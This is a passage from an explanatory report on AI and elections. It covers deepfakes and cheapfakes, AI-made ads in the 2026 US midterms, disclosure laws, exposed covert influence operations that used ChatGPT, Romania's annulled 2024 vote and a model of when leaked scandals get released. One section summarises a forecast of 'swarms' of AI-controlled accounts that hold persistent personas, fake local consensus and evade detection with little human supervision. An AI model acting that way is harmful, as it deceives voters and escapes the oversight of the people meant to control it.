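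The News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit, found cheapfakes, which are made without AI, seven times as often as AI-generated content in its record of misinformation about the US election. In one cheapfake from India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory.

AI was seldom necessary in 2024, but fakes can still do harm. If a cheapfake can lose a candidate votes, so can a deepfake that replaces it. The cost estimates are also for single items. A few hundred dollars is little for one clip, but paying that for each of the thousands of versions that Orlow's opponent might want would be a serious expense. A fake that everyone took for real would also be missing from WIRED's list and from the longer one, with 133 entries, compiled by the German Marshall Fund, a research organisation.

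Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2025) compiled the fullest record of deepfakes in a single campaign in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*. They collected 231 deepfakes, mostly still images, from around the 2024 US presidential election and compared their dates with 21 key events, such as debates and party conventions. New deepfakes clustered around these events and spiked ahead of them, and posts with deepfakes drew more likes and comments in the run-up.

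Those spikes fell on six days between 14 and 20 August, which account for 149 of the 231 items, including 50 on 18 August. The Democratic convention opened on 19 August, though the study gives the 21st. Someone trying to swing the vote would be unlikely to concentrate on August, because the effect would have eleven weeks to fade. The convention may not have caused the spikes either. On 13 August, X had released an image generator with few restrictions in its chatbot Grok, and users immediately started making pictures of politicians.

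Postiglione and colleagues say they studied correlation, not causation. They drew on fact-checkers and news alerts, so part of the rise in recorded deepfakes before big events could come from fact-checkers looking harder. The study describes when people make and share deepfakes, and has no data on votes.

### Why researchers expect small effects

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that the fears about 2024 were exaggerated, mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI. Mass persuasion is hard with any tool. People have so much else to read and watch that a campaign struggles to reach the voters it wants. Using AI to tailor messages has had little effect so far, which fits the small gain from personal data in the British chatbot study. Party loyalty, income and social ties shape votes more than campaign material does, and people choose whom to listen to. Simon and Altay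 think politicians' willingness to lie mattered more in 2024 than AI did.

Much of their evidence concerns ordinary campaigning. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections with nine of their own, and found that the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Another team sent political ads to 2 million persuadable voters for eight months and found small effects on turnout, which a smaller experiment would have missed. Another experiment removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 vote, and found no effect on turnout or on how they felt about the candidates.

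These are good reasons to expect little from a deepfake that a campaign uses as an ad. But the experiment that removed all political ads removed both parties' messages, so it would find no effect even if each side's ads were winning votes from the other. Most of the other experiments add one message to a campaign that already has many, in races where party labels tell voters most of what they want to know. A fake could do more in a primary, or in a local race where voters don't know the candidates. Simon and Altay also wrote in July 2025, before campaigns had spent much on AI-made ads.

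### The midterms of 2026

The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track American campaign advertising, started counting ads that AI had generated or altered. In May 2026, its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) put spending on them at $19.7 million or more. By early September the totals were 164 ads and just under $80 million, according to the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). By mid-October they were 220 ads and at least $137 million, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

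After the vote, Deck (2026) reported a total from the journalism institute Poynter in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The $187 million was more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle, so campaigns had spent at most about $60,000 on such ads in that cycle. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the 2026 ads.

The researchers found the ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, and say they must have missed many. They would probably notice an ad that used AI to make an opponent dance, but not one that used it to tidy up a background. The count may therefore make the typical AI-made ad seem more outlandish than it was, and it could distort the split between the parties if one side used AI in less noticeable ways.

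Even $187 million is a small part of total ad spending. Advertisers spent about $960 million on US Senate races alone between 8 September and 11 October, according to figures in the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). Over roughly the same weeks, known spending on AI-made ads for all offices rose by about $57 million, or about 6% of the Senate total.

Many of the ads were meant to make viewers laugh, as a newspaper cartoon would, rather than to fool them. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes ads showing Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman, and Steve Hilton, who ran for governor of California, as a gladiator before a cheering crowd. In January, Ken Paxton, a Republican running for the Senate in Texas, shared a partly AI-made video of his primary opponent John Cornyn dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett, according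 to the Texas Tribune (2026).

Other ads were more like Orlow's hospital video. Chris Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads* (2026) describes one in which New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, walks beside the city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and reminds him not to say "affordable". She never said this and the walk never took place, but the ad had no disclaimer.

Judging what AI added requires comparing these ads with the ones campaigns would otherwise have run. Most of the $187 million bought airtime and online placement, and without AI the campaigns would presumably have spent much of it on attack ads with actors, stock footage and unflattering photographs. In the Utah experiment, synthetic campaign videos changed opinions about as much as real ones. If that holds for television ads, AI made the commercials cheaper and quicker to produce but changed few votes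 beyond those ordinary ads would have changed. The exceptions would be ads that faked an opponent saying something damaging, because an actor reading the same lines would not have looked like evidence.

### What James Talarico's victory can tell us

Opponents of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, repeatedly used synthetic media against him. A deepfake of him came out in the spring, and in June a conservative nonprofit released several more AI-generated ads, which misrepresented his words and positions, according to *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026). By September a deepfake from his race against Paxton was prominent enough that *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) presented it as a sign of the risks of AI campaign ads. Talarico won the seat.

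We can't tell from Talarico's win whether the ads worked, because we don't know how he would have done without them. Suppose the fakes reached 40% of voters, 55% of voters were not already on Paxton's side, and the persuasion rate was 3%, the low end of the original estimates for Fox News. By the formula for votes gained, Paxton would have picked up about 0.7 points. If all those votes came from Talarico, the fakes would have cut his lead by 1.3 points. A shift of that size could decide a close race, but nobody could detect it from the final result alone.

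Comparing candidates who faced deepfakes with candidates who didn't can't show whether deepfakes changed a result. Attackers spend their money on opponents who might win, so the targets could do better than other candidates even if every ad lost them votes. The same reasoning applies to Hilton, who lost his race for governor after appearing as a gladiator. The parties' overall results can't settle the question either, because midterm elections usually go against the president's party, which ran most of the AI-made ads in 2026.

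Texans also saw a great deal of other advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project found that advertisers spent more than $112 million on the Senate race between 8 and 27 September. Outside groups paid for 82.5% of the advertising, and Paxton's campaign paid for almost none. A voter who saw a fake Talarico probably also saw ordinary attacks on him, attacks on Paxton and Talarico's own ads. Voters had months to forget the fakes from spring and June, unless Talarico's opponents kept showing them.

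A natural experiment would be a better test. Television ads follow the boundaries of media markets, so two neighbouring counties with similar voters can see quite different commercials. If a fake ran heavily in one market and not in the next, researchers could compare how much each county's vote had changed since the previous election. This might detect an effect of several points, but could easily miss one of half a point. It wouldn't work for online ads that target individuals. To measure their effect, a campaign would have to choose at random who saw the ad, much as Rick Perry's campaign did with its television markets, and then publish the result. A month after the vote, nobody seems to have published an estimate of either kind.

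### Disclosure laws

No federal law requires American campaigns to say when an ad uses AI, so the rules depend on the state. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley, counts more than 30 states that had passed some relevant law by June. The polling site FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) cites a count of at least 29 states that prohibit or restrict AI in campaign ads. The most common requirement is a label. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), Ridout and Franz, two directors of the Wesleyan project, point to this patchwork of state laws to explain why many of the ads don't disclose their use of AI.

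In the September count, 69% of the ads had no disclaimer, and they accounted for 78% of the spending, so campaigns spent more on the average unlabeled ad than on the average labeled one. By October, the share of AI campaign videos without a disclaimer had risen above 70%, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

There is little sign that the laws kept fakes off the air. The television station KEYT reports that the spring deepfake of Talarico ran with the words "AI GENERATED" on it. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments suggest that such a label removes only part of the harm.

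Texas has had a tougher law since 2019. Anyone who makes and distributes a deepfake video to hurt a candidate or influence an election can go to jail for up to a year. But the law applies only in the 30 days before an election, and only if the video was "created with the intent to deceive". For the November vote, that period began in early October, months after the spring and June fakes came out. Someone who clearly labelled their deepfake could also easily argue that they didn't intend to deceive anyone.

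Elsewhere the consequences came late or not at all. Oregon requires disclosure, and its secretary of state investigated Jonathan Lockwood over AI videos he posted while running for Congress. He lost the Republican primary in May, and the case was still open in July, according to the public broadcaster OPB (2026). In Wisconsin, the Democrat Rebecca Cooke sent her opponent, Representative Derrick Van Orden, a letter demanding he stop posting AI ads about her.

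Texas bans election deepfakes only in the 30 days before a vote, which makes some sense because the effect of a late fake has less time to fade. But there is also less time for anyone to act on a late fake. A prosecutor who started work on the morning the Slovak clip came out would have had two days before the vote.

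## Can a covert AI media campaign reach many people and stay hidden?

American political campaigns bought an audience for their AI-made ads in 2026, and mostly didn't mind voters knowing they were ads. A covert campaign has to find an audience without anyone noticing the effort. The covert campaigns that investigators have exposed mostly reached few people, and several were discovered because their operators were careless. The main possible exception is Romania's 2024 presidential election, where people dispute both how many voters were reached and whether a covert campaign was responsible.

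### Russia's Twitter accounts in 2016

Before the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, a company close to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that impersonated Americans. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American users several times during the campaign and matched their answers with the posts in their feeds. They estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the agency's posts.

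This exposure was very uneven, with 1% of users accounting for 70% of it and 10% accounting for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news outlets and 35 from politicians. The median user's feed contained none from the Russian accounts. Strong Republicans got about nine times as many of these posts as Democrats or independents, so most of them went to people who already supported Donald Trump.

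Twitter users who were more exposed to the Russian posts did not detectably change their views on eight campaign issues, or their choice between Trump and Hillary Clinton, more than other users did. In 95% of Eady and colleagues' simulations, the posts gained Trump less than 0.7 points among Twitter users, who were about a fifth of American adults. Across the whole electorate, 0.7 points becomes about 0.15, which would change the margin between the candidates by 0.3 points if every vote came from Clinton. Trump carried Michigan by 0.2 points but Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by more than 0.7 each, and Clinton needed all three to win.

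One per cent of the study's 1,496 participants is 15 people, so its findings about heavy exposure depend on a handful of users. The study did not assign exposure at random, and Eady and colleagues warn against reading the results as proof of cause and effect. They studied only Twitter, which leaves out the agency's work on Facebook and the theft of Democratic Party emails in the same year.

They also found that by election day, 75% to 80% of the exposure came through retweets by ordinary accounts that people had chosen to follow, so the campaign's reach depended mostly on real users passing posts on. They found, too, that 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the content that reached people's feeds. A language model can let Orlow's opponent run forty thousand accounts instead of four thousand, but if 2016 is any guide, a few dozen will produce nearly all the content that people see.

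### What exposed campaigns have reached since

OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its tools covered operators in Russia, China, Iran and Israel. According to Michigan Public (2024), they used AI to write comments in several languages, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, draw cartoons and fix code. They could produce more content, but they still lacked a way to get it in front of people.

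Later figures suggest that many covert AI campaigns still get little attention. OpenAI (2025) reported that an Iranian operation posed as Latinos on X, where its typical post got 150 to 350 views and no likes. A Russian operation, Newstop Africa, had 172 followers on its main X account and put an AI newsreader on YouTube. OpenAI (2025) counted about 5,100 views per video but found no sign that anyone had shared the videos or that the press had cited them.

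OpenAI rates such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six according to how far the material spreads beyond the accounts that post it. The Iranian operation was in category one. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) put a more elaborate project at the lower end of category three. Its operators ran a fake research institute that claimed to be in Israel, and used ChatGPT mostly to write posts promoting it. The institute's website had a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of other people's work. Posts got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The AI-written posts led investigators to the institute.

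#### Storm-1516

Storm-1516 is a Russian operation that spreads invented stories through fake news websites and staged or manipulated videos. It has been active in the United States, Germany and France. Many consider its architect to be John Mark Dougan, a former American sheriff's deputy who lives in Russia. On 10 November 2026, a week after the midterms, hackers published data from his devices in something close to a hack-and-leak.

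*Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation “Storm-1516”* (Hock, 2026) was written for CORRECTIV, a German investigative outlet that saw the data before publication. The files confirm that a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, paid for Dougan's activity. They include messages from a man whom earlier press reports place in Unit 29155, the part of Russian military intelligence responsible for sabotage and political influence. In 2022 and 2023 he regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running the fake websites. The AI part of the operation was a program that Dougan wrote to spread AI-assisted articles in bulk, according to *Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront* (Bernhard, 2026). The data are incomplete and came from an anonymous source, and CORRECTIV could only check samples, but one person confirmed having sent an email that appears in the data.

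In the correspondence, the operation looks less formidable than its reputation. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) describes the same files for The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. In May 2022 the intelligence officer asked Dougan to share two links on his Telegram channel, one of them to a channel with fewer than 1,000 subscribers. Dougan earned almost nothing and fell out with his employers. By March 2026 he was furious with the Russian government because its blocking of Telegram threatened to cut off his work.

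The campaign can still find an audience, mainly through influencers who share its stories. On 20 October 2026 it released videos that baselessly accused James Talarico of sexual assault, and one post got more than 1.3 million views, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). About eight million Texans voted in the 2022 midterms. If every view had come from a different Texas voter, and the video had persuaded 3% of those who didn't already support Ken Paxton, he would have gained about a quarter of a percentage point. Many of the views must have come from people outside Texas, repeat viewers, or bots, so the real gain was probably much smaller.

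Storm-1516 was already publicly known by then, but exposure did not stop it from releasing more videos. The Washington Post had described Dougan's work with Russian military intelligence in October 2024. Dougan liked his photograph in the article and sent it to all his friends. CORRECTIV exposed the operation's interference in the German election in January 2025, the European Union sanctioned Dougan later that year, and Germany summoned the Russian ambassador in December. Researchers attributed the Talarico videos to the network within days.

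#### Deepfaked celebrities

A second Russian network, Matryoshka, posted videos that used AI-generated faces and voices to show Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher telling Americans not to vote for Democrats. The videos carried the logos of real news outlets. Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian accounts, warned about them in early September 2026, two months before the election.

On X these posts recorded tens or hundreds of thousands of views, but Bloomberg found, according to Meduza, that the numbers were largely fake. A clip could collect up to 200,000 views in its first hour and then no more, with almost no likes or reposts. The real audience is therefore unknown and may have been tiny. Whoever bought the views may have wanted X's ranking to treat the clips as popular, or to impress a boss.

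In October, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes said that a classified intelligence report described a Russian campaign that used AI tools to discredit candidates. Both are Democrats, the party the celebrity videos attacked, and the public can't read the report. But Bot Blocker had blamed a Russian network weeks earlier, based on the accounts' public behaviour.

#### Seven invented authors

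OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two campaigns that worked through other people's publications. The Iranian one used ChatGPT to invent seven authors and to pitch and polish their long articles, mostly about the war between the US and Iran. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that almost 100 of the articles were published. At least 21 appeared in the Middle East Monitor, a British site. Others ran in the community section of Daily Kos, an American site where anyone can post without an editor's approval, so the total somewhat overstates the campaign's success.

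Nobody has published readership figures for these articles, but OpenAI concluded that placing stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher, thinks AI made a real difference, because a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write English that real outlets would publish.

The Russian operation in the same report reached further with less AI. Its operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet covered one event, a Polish outlet picked up the story in July, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then proposed barring people who profess support for Bandera.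 OpenAI rated the operation category five, the highest rating it has given to an operation it disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The rating measures how far a story spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind, and the politician may already have been inclined to make such a proposal.

The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, which helped OpenAI catch them. In some of these reports, they took credit for events they had not caused. People who run or sell influence campaigns have a reason to exaggerate, and much of what outsiders know about such campaigns comes from documents these people wrote.

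### Romania, 2024

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who opposed aid to Ukraine, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024, with 22.9% of the vote. A few weeks earlier, most polls had put him in single digits. He declared that he had spent nothing on his campaign. Elena Lasconi, a liberal mayor, came second with 19.2%, and the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, missed the run-off by about 2,700 votes.

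Much of Georgescu's campaign had happened on TikTok, which had about nine million users in a country of 19 million. On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified summaries from the intelligence services. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, including nearly 800 that dated from 2016 and had done little until then. One TikTok user had paid about $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. TikTok had also treated other candidates' videos as election material but not his, which the services said had given him more exposure. The summaries likened the campaign to Russian operations in Ukraine and Moldova but included no proof that Russia had run it.

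Two days later, after Romanians abroad had started voting in the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. Its reasons included undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology and AI. But the published summaries mostly concern paid promotion, coordinated accounts and feed ranking, and contain little about synthetic media.

#### Was a hidden campaign decisive?

Georgescu finished 3.8 points ahead of Ciolacu, so he would have missed the run-off if about one in six of his voters had stayed at home. If 45% of voters saw the covert promotion and hardly any of them already supported him, the promotion needed a persuasion rate of about 9% to win him those votes. This is above the original 3% to 8% range for Fox News, but it isn't absurd. Voters in a crowded first round switch between similar candidates more easily than between parties, and some late deciders had probably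 never heard of him. His sudden rise also fits a hidden push, and it is at least clear that money was spent on promoting him.

But a coordinated network and a popular candidate can produce the same surge, and researchers can't separate the effect of the paid accounts from that of genuine interest in the videos. Georgescu posted openly and attracted many real fans. The polls may also have missed supporters who distrust pollsters, as they probably did in Slovakia.

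Accounts differ on who was responsible. On 20 December the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition. The influencers had described an ideal president without naming anyone, and comments under their videos then named Georgescu. The party said somebody had hijacked its campaign. Romanian prosecutors blamed a Russian operation when they charged Georgescu in September 2025 with supporting an attempt to overthrow the constitutional order. He denies wrongdoing. In February 2026 Republicans on the judiciary committee of the US House of Representatives published a report saying TikTok had told the European Commission that it found no evidence of a 25,000-account network tied to Georgescu.

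The authorities barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun, so George Simion, another far-right candidate, took up his cause. Simion won 41% in the first round before losing the run-off to Nicușor Dan. In November, he and Georgescu together had won about 37%. If covert promotion had created Georgescu's support from nothing, some of it should have disappeared once the promotion was widely known and TikTok was under scrutiny. This isn't conclusive, because anger at the annulment may have sustained that support. Most likely, these voters were already open to the far right, and TikTok, with or without paid help, determined which far-right candidate they chose. That was enough to change who might have become president, because third place in November's first round was 2,700 votes behind second. Fox News similarly had more influence on contests within the Republican Party than on those between the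 parties.

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections based only on classified intelligence, and should show that violations could have affected the result. Romania's court gave more detail about the violations than about their effect. Belief in the campaign led the court to cancel the election, which was a larger effect than any the campaign had on the first round.

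### Why the next campaign may be better

The operations described so far used existing tools and were caught. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue that the next kind will be harder to catch. They define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep their own identities and memories, work towards a common goal, and adapt to the people they talk to with little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts posted the same text at the same time, so investigators learned to look for copies. Accounts in a swarm would each write differently, join different communities, and stay for months. They could also test messages on real users and share what worked with each other.

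The main danger, on this view, is a false impression of consensus. Forty accounts that have spent a year in a county's discussion groups, arguing about school buses and recommending plumbers, seem to represent local opinion, whereas forty that complain about Orlow in identical words look like a campaign.

This is a forecast based on what the technology can do, and the paper documents no swarm that has swayed an election. The forecast is more convincing about secrecy than about reach. An account with its own personality still needs followers, and the agency's experience in 2016 suggests that most accounts never get them. Accounts can get around this by working inside existing groups, which already have an audience, but a group of three thousand people is small, so a campaign would need very many of them.

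There is some evidence that operators are moving toward covert campaigns with wide reach. *Generative Propaganda* found people using AI to get past moderators in India and Taiwan. That finding comes from interviews, and nobody measured how many posts got through or who saw them.

The most ambitious known system belongs to GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose internal documents reached researchers at Vanderbilt University in 2025. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that GoLaxy seems to be using generative AI for influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Two of the Vanderbilt researchers discuss the documents on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025). According to Lawfare's summary, the documents describe a system that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates fake personas that are hard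 to expose. They also mention work on Hong Kong's 2020 protests and Taiwan's 2024 election. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reports that the system uses DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and a state-linked company's supercomputers.

GoLaxy denied to the New York Times that it had built a bot network or done any election work, and its documents may be partly sales material. In Taiwan, the candidate Beijing liked least won the presidency in 2024, although we don't know by how much he would have won otherwise. Personal data barely helped the chatbots in the British experiments, so the psychological profiles may be less useful than they sound. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that it remains open whether they influence public opinion.

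More convincing fakes may matter less to secrecy than people assume. The Brennan Center, an American policy institute, found that every AI tool it tested in 2026 produced convincing false election images, and that most chatbots couldn't recognise such images, sometimes even their own (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). That makes it harder for voters to check a picture. But the operations above were exposed by a memo to the boss, a view count that suddenly stopped rising or a hack of someone's computer, not by anyone examining a picture closely.

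### The campaigns nobody found

Everything known about covert campaigns comes from those that were exposed. This sample is biased in at least two ways, and the biases push in opposite directions.

Careless operators are easier to catch. OpenAI can see what people do with ChatGPT, so it can catch operators who use it, especially those who ask it to write their internal reports. It has no such record of an operator who runs a downloadable model on his own computers. The best operators are therefore probably more skilled than the exposed campaigns suggest.

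Large campaigns are also easier to notice. Suppose there are a hundred small campaigns and ten large ones, and investigators find 20% of the small and 80% of the large. They will know about twenty small campaigns and eight large ones, so 29% of the campaigns they know about will be large, compared with 9% of all campaigns. If detection works this way, hidden campaigns tend to be smaller than known ones, which is reassuring and suggests that the many campaigns with a few hundred views per post are typical.

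Neither argument excludes a large, careful campaign. People in Romania spotted a campaign from its results, because a candidate did far better than the polls had predicted. But if a campaign moved one voter in a hundred in a race already within two points, the result would look like an ordinary close election, and no test described here would detect the campaign afterwards. So hidden campaigns that produce large, unexplained swings are probably rare, but ones that produce one-point shifts can't be ruled out.

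At least one decisive covert operation stayed hidden for years. In April 1972 the West German chancellor, Willy Brandt, survived a no-confidence vote because the opposition fell two votes short, and East Germany's former spymaster Markus Wolf later confirmed that his service had bought one member of parliament. The operation could stay secret because it needed so few people. A media campaign would have to reach hundreds of thousands of people to have the same effect on an electorate.

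### Growing large while staying secret

Most ways of reaching more people also make a campaign easier to expose. Storm-1516 uses influencers, who can talk to reporters. Matryoshka appears to have bought views, which leave a pattern. The invented Iranian authors needed editors to publish them, and editors can look up a byline. The Peruvian story spread furthest because real journalists and a real politician repeated it, but at each step someone could have asked who sent the first email.

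Replacing paid writers with AI removes some witnesses who might have gone to the press, but influencers, editors and platform staff could still expose the campaign. This suggests that a campaign run by outsiders will either stay small or soon be exposed. It can still succeed before then. The Romanian files came out ten days after the first round, too late to affect that vote and only just in time for the run-off.

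Reach and secrecy also conflict less than they seem to, because a campaign can be well known to specialists and still fool its audience. Suppose a newspaper reveals in March that a firm is running four thousand fake accounts against Orlow. In October a nurse sees the hospital video because her cousin shared it, and neither of them has heard of the firm. After the exposure, though, Orlow's party, the platform and the police know where to look, so the firm loses more accounts with each new video, and each video has less time to spread.

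A platform owner can run a covert campaign most easily, because he needs no influencers, bought views or invented authors. The engineers who change the ranking would know about it, and a researcher who can compare enough people's feeds might detect it.

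## How does a timed leak work, and why does the moment matter?

An outsider who runs a covert campaign has to find an audience while hiding from investigators. Someone with a genuine, damaging document can leave most of the distribution to journalists and the target's rivals, who spread it openly and for their own reasons. The leaker still has to hide her own role, but she has far fewer people and accounts to hide.

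### From a private file to the front page

In Orlow's race, the leaker holds forty emails. She picks the one that looks worst, decides when voters should see it, and passes it to an intermediary, such as a reporter, a public relations agency or a lawyer. A newspaper confirms that the email is genuine and prints it. Orlow's rival quotes it that afternoon, other outlets cover the speech, and reporters ask Orlow about it wherever she goes. The firm with four thousand fake accounts would have to pay for this attention.

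People repeat a leaked email when its author can't deny writing it, because they can do so safely. An editor who prints a forgery, by contrast, may have to retract it, and a candidate who quotes one may look dishonest.

Genuine material isn't enough to get a leak published, though. The Taipei Times (2017) reports that hackers linked to Russia stole files from the US Anti-Doping Agency in 2016 and then struggled to place them with American and British outlets. Editors give a leak free distribution only if they think their readers don't already know what it reveals and would want to.

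A reporter who confirms that the email is genuine still doesn't know whether the other thirty-nine emails contradict it. The reporter can ask for them, but the leaker can refuse, or offer the email to a competitor who asks fewer questions.

A leaker can also mislead by how she presents the material. In October 2026 anonymous hackers launched a website about the internal emails of the AfD, Germany's far-right party. According to The Insider's *Anonymous hackers leak alleged email archive with hundreds of thousands of messages* (2026), the site at first held no emails, only short software-made summaries of 421,179 messages. The site sorted the messages into categories such as racism and antisemitism and rated each for severity, from low to critical, so visitors saw the hackers' judgments before they could read the emails.

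Journalists soon had about 300 gigabytes of the material. After a week, Valerie Höhne, a reporter at the Süddeutsche Zeitung, had found no "smoking gun", according to Übermedien's *„Noch keine ,Smoking Gun‘ gefunden* (2026). Hollenstein and Meinhardt (2026), in *AfD-Hackerangriff*, had warned readers of the Berliner Morgenpost that going through the emails would take some time. A huge archive is therefore badly suited to a leaker who needs a headline on a particular day, because handing over more material gives journalists more control over the story and its date.

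### Four leaks tied to the Gulf states

James Shires, a scholar of cybersecurity, compares four hack-and-leak cases in *The Simulation of Scandal*. Each involved someone with influence in American politics, and each time the target or outside investigators blamed a foreign government, which denied it. Shires took the most prominent web pages about each case, nearly all news stories, and judged from the headlines whether each story was mainly about the leaked contents or the hack.

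| Target | Year | Government blamed | Leaker's cover | Target's response | Main subject of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farhad Azima, aviation businessman | 2016 | UAE or Iran | None | Lawsuits | Split about evenly |
| Yusuf Al-Otaiba, UAE ambassador in Washington | 2017 | Qatar or Russia | Activist group | Played the emails down | The contents |
| Elliott Broidy, Republican lobbyist | 2018 | Qatar | Activist group | Publicity, lawsuits, technical investigation | Split about evenly |
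| Jeff Bezos, founder of Amazon | 2019 | Saudi Arabia | None | Publicity, lawsuits, technical investigation | The hack |

The Al-Otaiba leak went best for the leaker. On 2 June 2017 a group calling itself GlobalLeaks sent the ambassador's emails to several American newsrooms, saying it wanted to show how lobbyists harmed American interests. Three days later the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Egypt cut ties with Qatar. Over the following months, each outlet found a story in the emails that suited its own readers. The New York Times wrote about Gulf states competing to host a Taliban embassy, the Wall Street Journal about the ambassador's relationship with a Malaysian state fund, and The Intercept about his private life.

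Getting a story published could still take persistence. The Azima leaker tried many outlets before the Associated Press published, according to Jay Solomon, a Wall Street Journal reporter who lost his job over his dealings with Azima. Broidy's lawsuits allege that public relations firms working for Qatar called many newsrooms and spoke often with the Associated Press shortly before it ran a story on his emails. In all four leaks, outlets covered a story for a few days, then dropped it until a new batch of documents came out. A leaker with a large archive can therefore keep a scandal going by releasing documents in batches, while one with a few texts and photographs may get only one chance.

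Shires warns that the discovery of a hack can overshadow the leak, and Bezos did the most to make this happen. Seventeen days after the National Enquirer exposed his affair, he wrote that the tabloid's owner had tried to blackmail him with intimate photographs, and his investigator later blamed Saudi Arabia. Because Bezos had disclosed the embarrassing part himself, reporters had little left to reveal except who was behind the leak. Al-Otaiba mostly played down his emails, which gave journalists no other story to pursue. Shires also thinks an activist cover name helps keep attention on the contents, even when few people believe it.

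These explanations are plausible, but four cases are too few to test them. The two leakers who posed as activists got the most coverage of their material, but half of the Broidy coverage was about the hack. The Bezos messages may not have come from a hack, since other reports traced them to the brother of the woman he was seeing. Al-Otaiba's emails may also have been more newsworthy than the others.

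The damage was often temporary. Broidy and Al-Otaiba were soon back in their usual political circles, and Bezos kept his influence. Azima fared worse, because a British judge relied heavily on the leaked material in ordering him to pay $4 million in a business dispute.

If Bezos had been a candidate and the story had come out nine days before the vote, his counter-attack would have arrived more than a week after it. That delay is a strong reason to leak late, but voters may wonder why a scandal has appeared at the last minute.

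### A theory of when to release

Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin (2017), in *When to Drop a Bombshell*, model this problem as a game between a candidate's opponents and a typical voter. The opponents want the voter to believe on election day that the candidate is unfit for office. They may obtain scandalous material at a random time, and they know whether it is "real" (closer scrutiny would confirm that she is unfit) or "fake" (scrutiny would clear her). The voter doesn't know whether the opponents have any material, or whether a scandal they release is real. The opponents can release the material at once, save it for later or never use it. Once it is out, the voter gradually learns more about it until election day.

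In this model, a genuine document can create a fake scandal. If the other thirty-nine emails would clear Orlow, leaking the fortieth creates a fake scandal, even though she wrote every word of it.

Opponents with a fake scandal would like to release it on the last day, when nobody has time to check it. But if they all did that, voters would distrust last-day scandals, and releasing earlier would look more honest. Opponents with a real scandal benefit from both scrutiny and looking more honest, so in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, they release it as soon as they get it. Those with a fake wait until the final stretch, when voters' growing suspicion exactly cancels the benefit of avoiding scrutiny. They then do equally well by releasing it at any moment or staying silent.

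Suppose Orlow's campaign lasts a hundred days. Her opponents have a 1% chance each day of coming into possession of something, scrutiny exposes a fake with a 2% chance each day, and voters start out thinking it equally likely that she is fit or unfit. These are the values that Gratton and colleagues use in a diagram, spread over a hundred days. Their formulas then give the following chances, in voters' minds, that Orlow is unfit:

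| Day of release | Right after the release | On election day, if the scandal is real | On election day, if it is fake (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| 60 | 58% | 75% | 34% |
| 80 | 41% | 50% | 34% |
| 100 | 34% | 34% | 34% |

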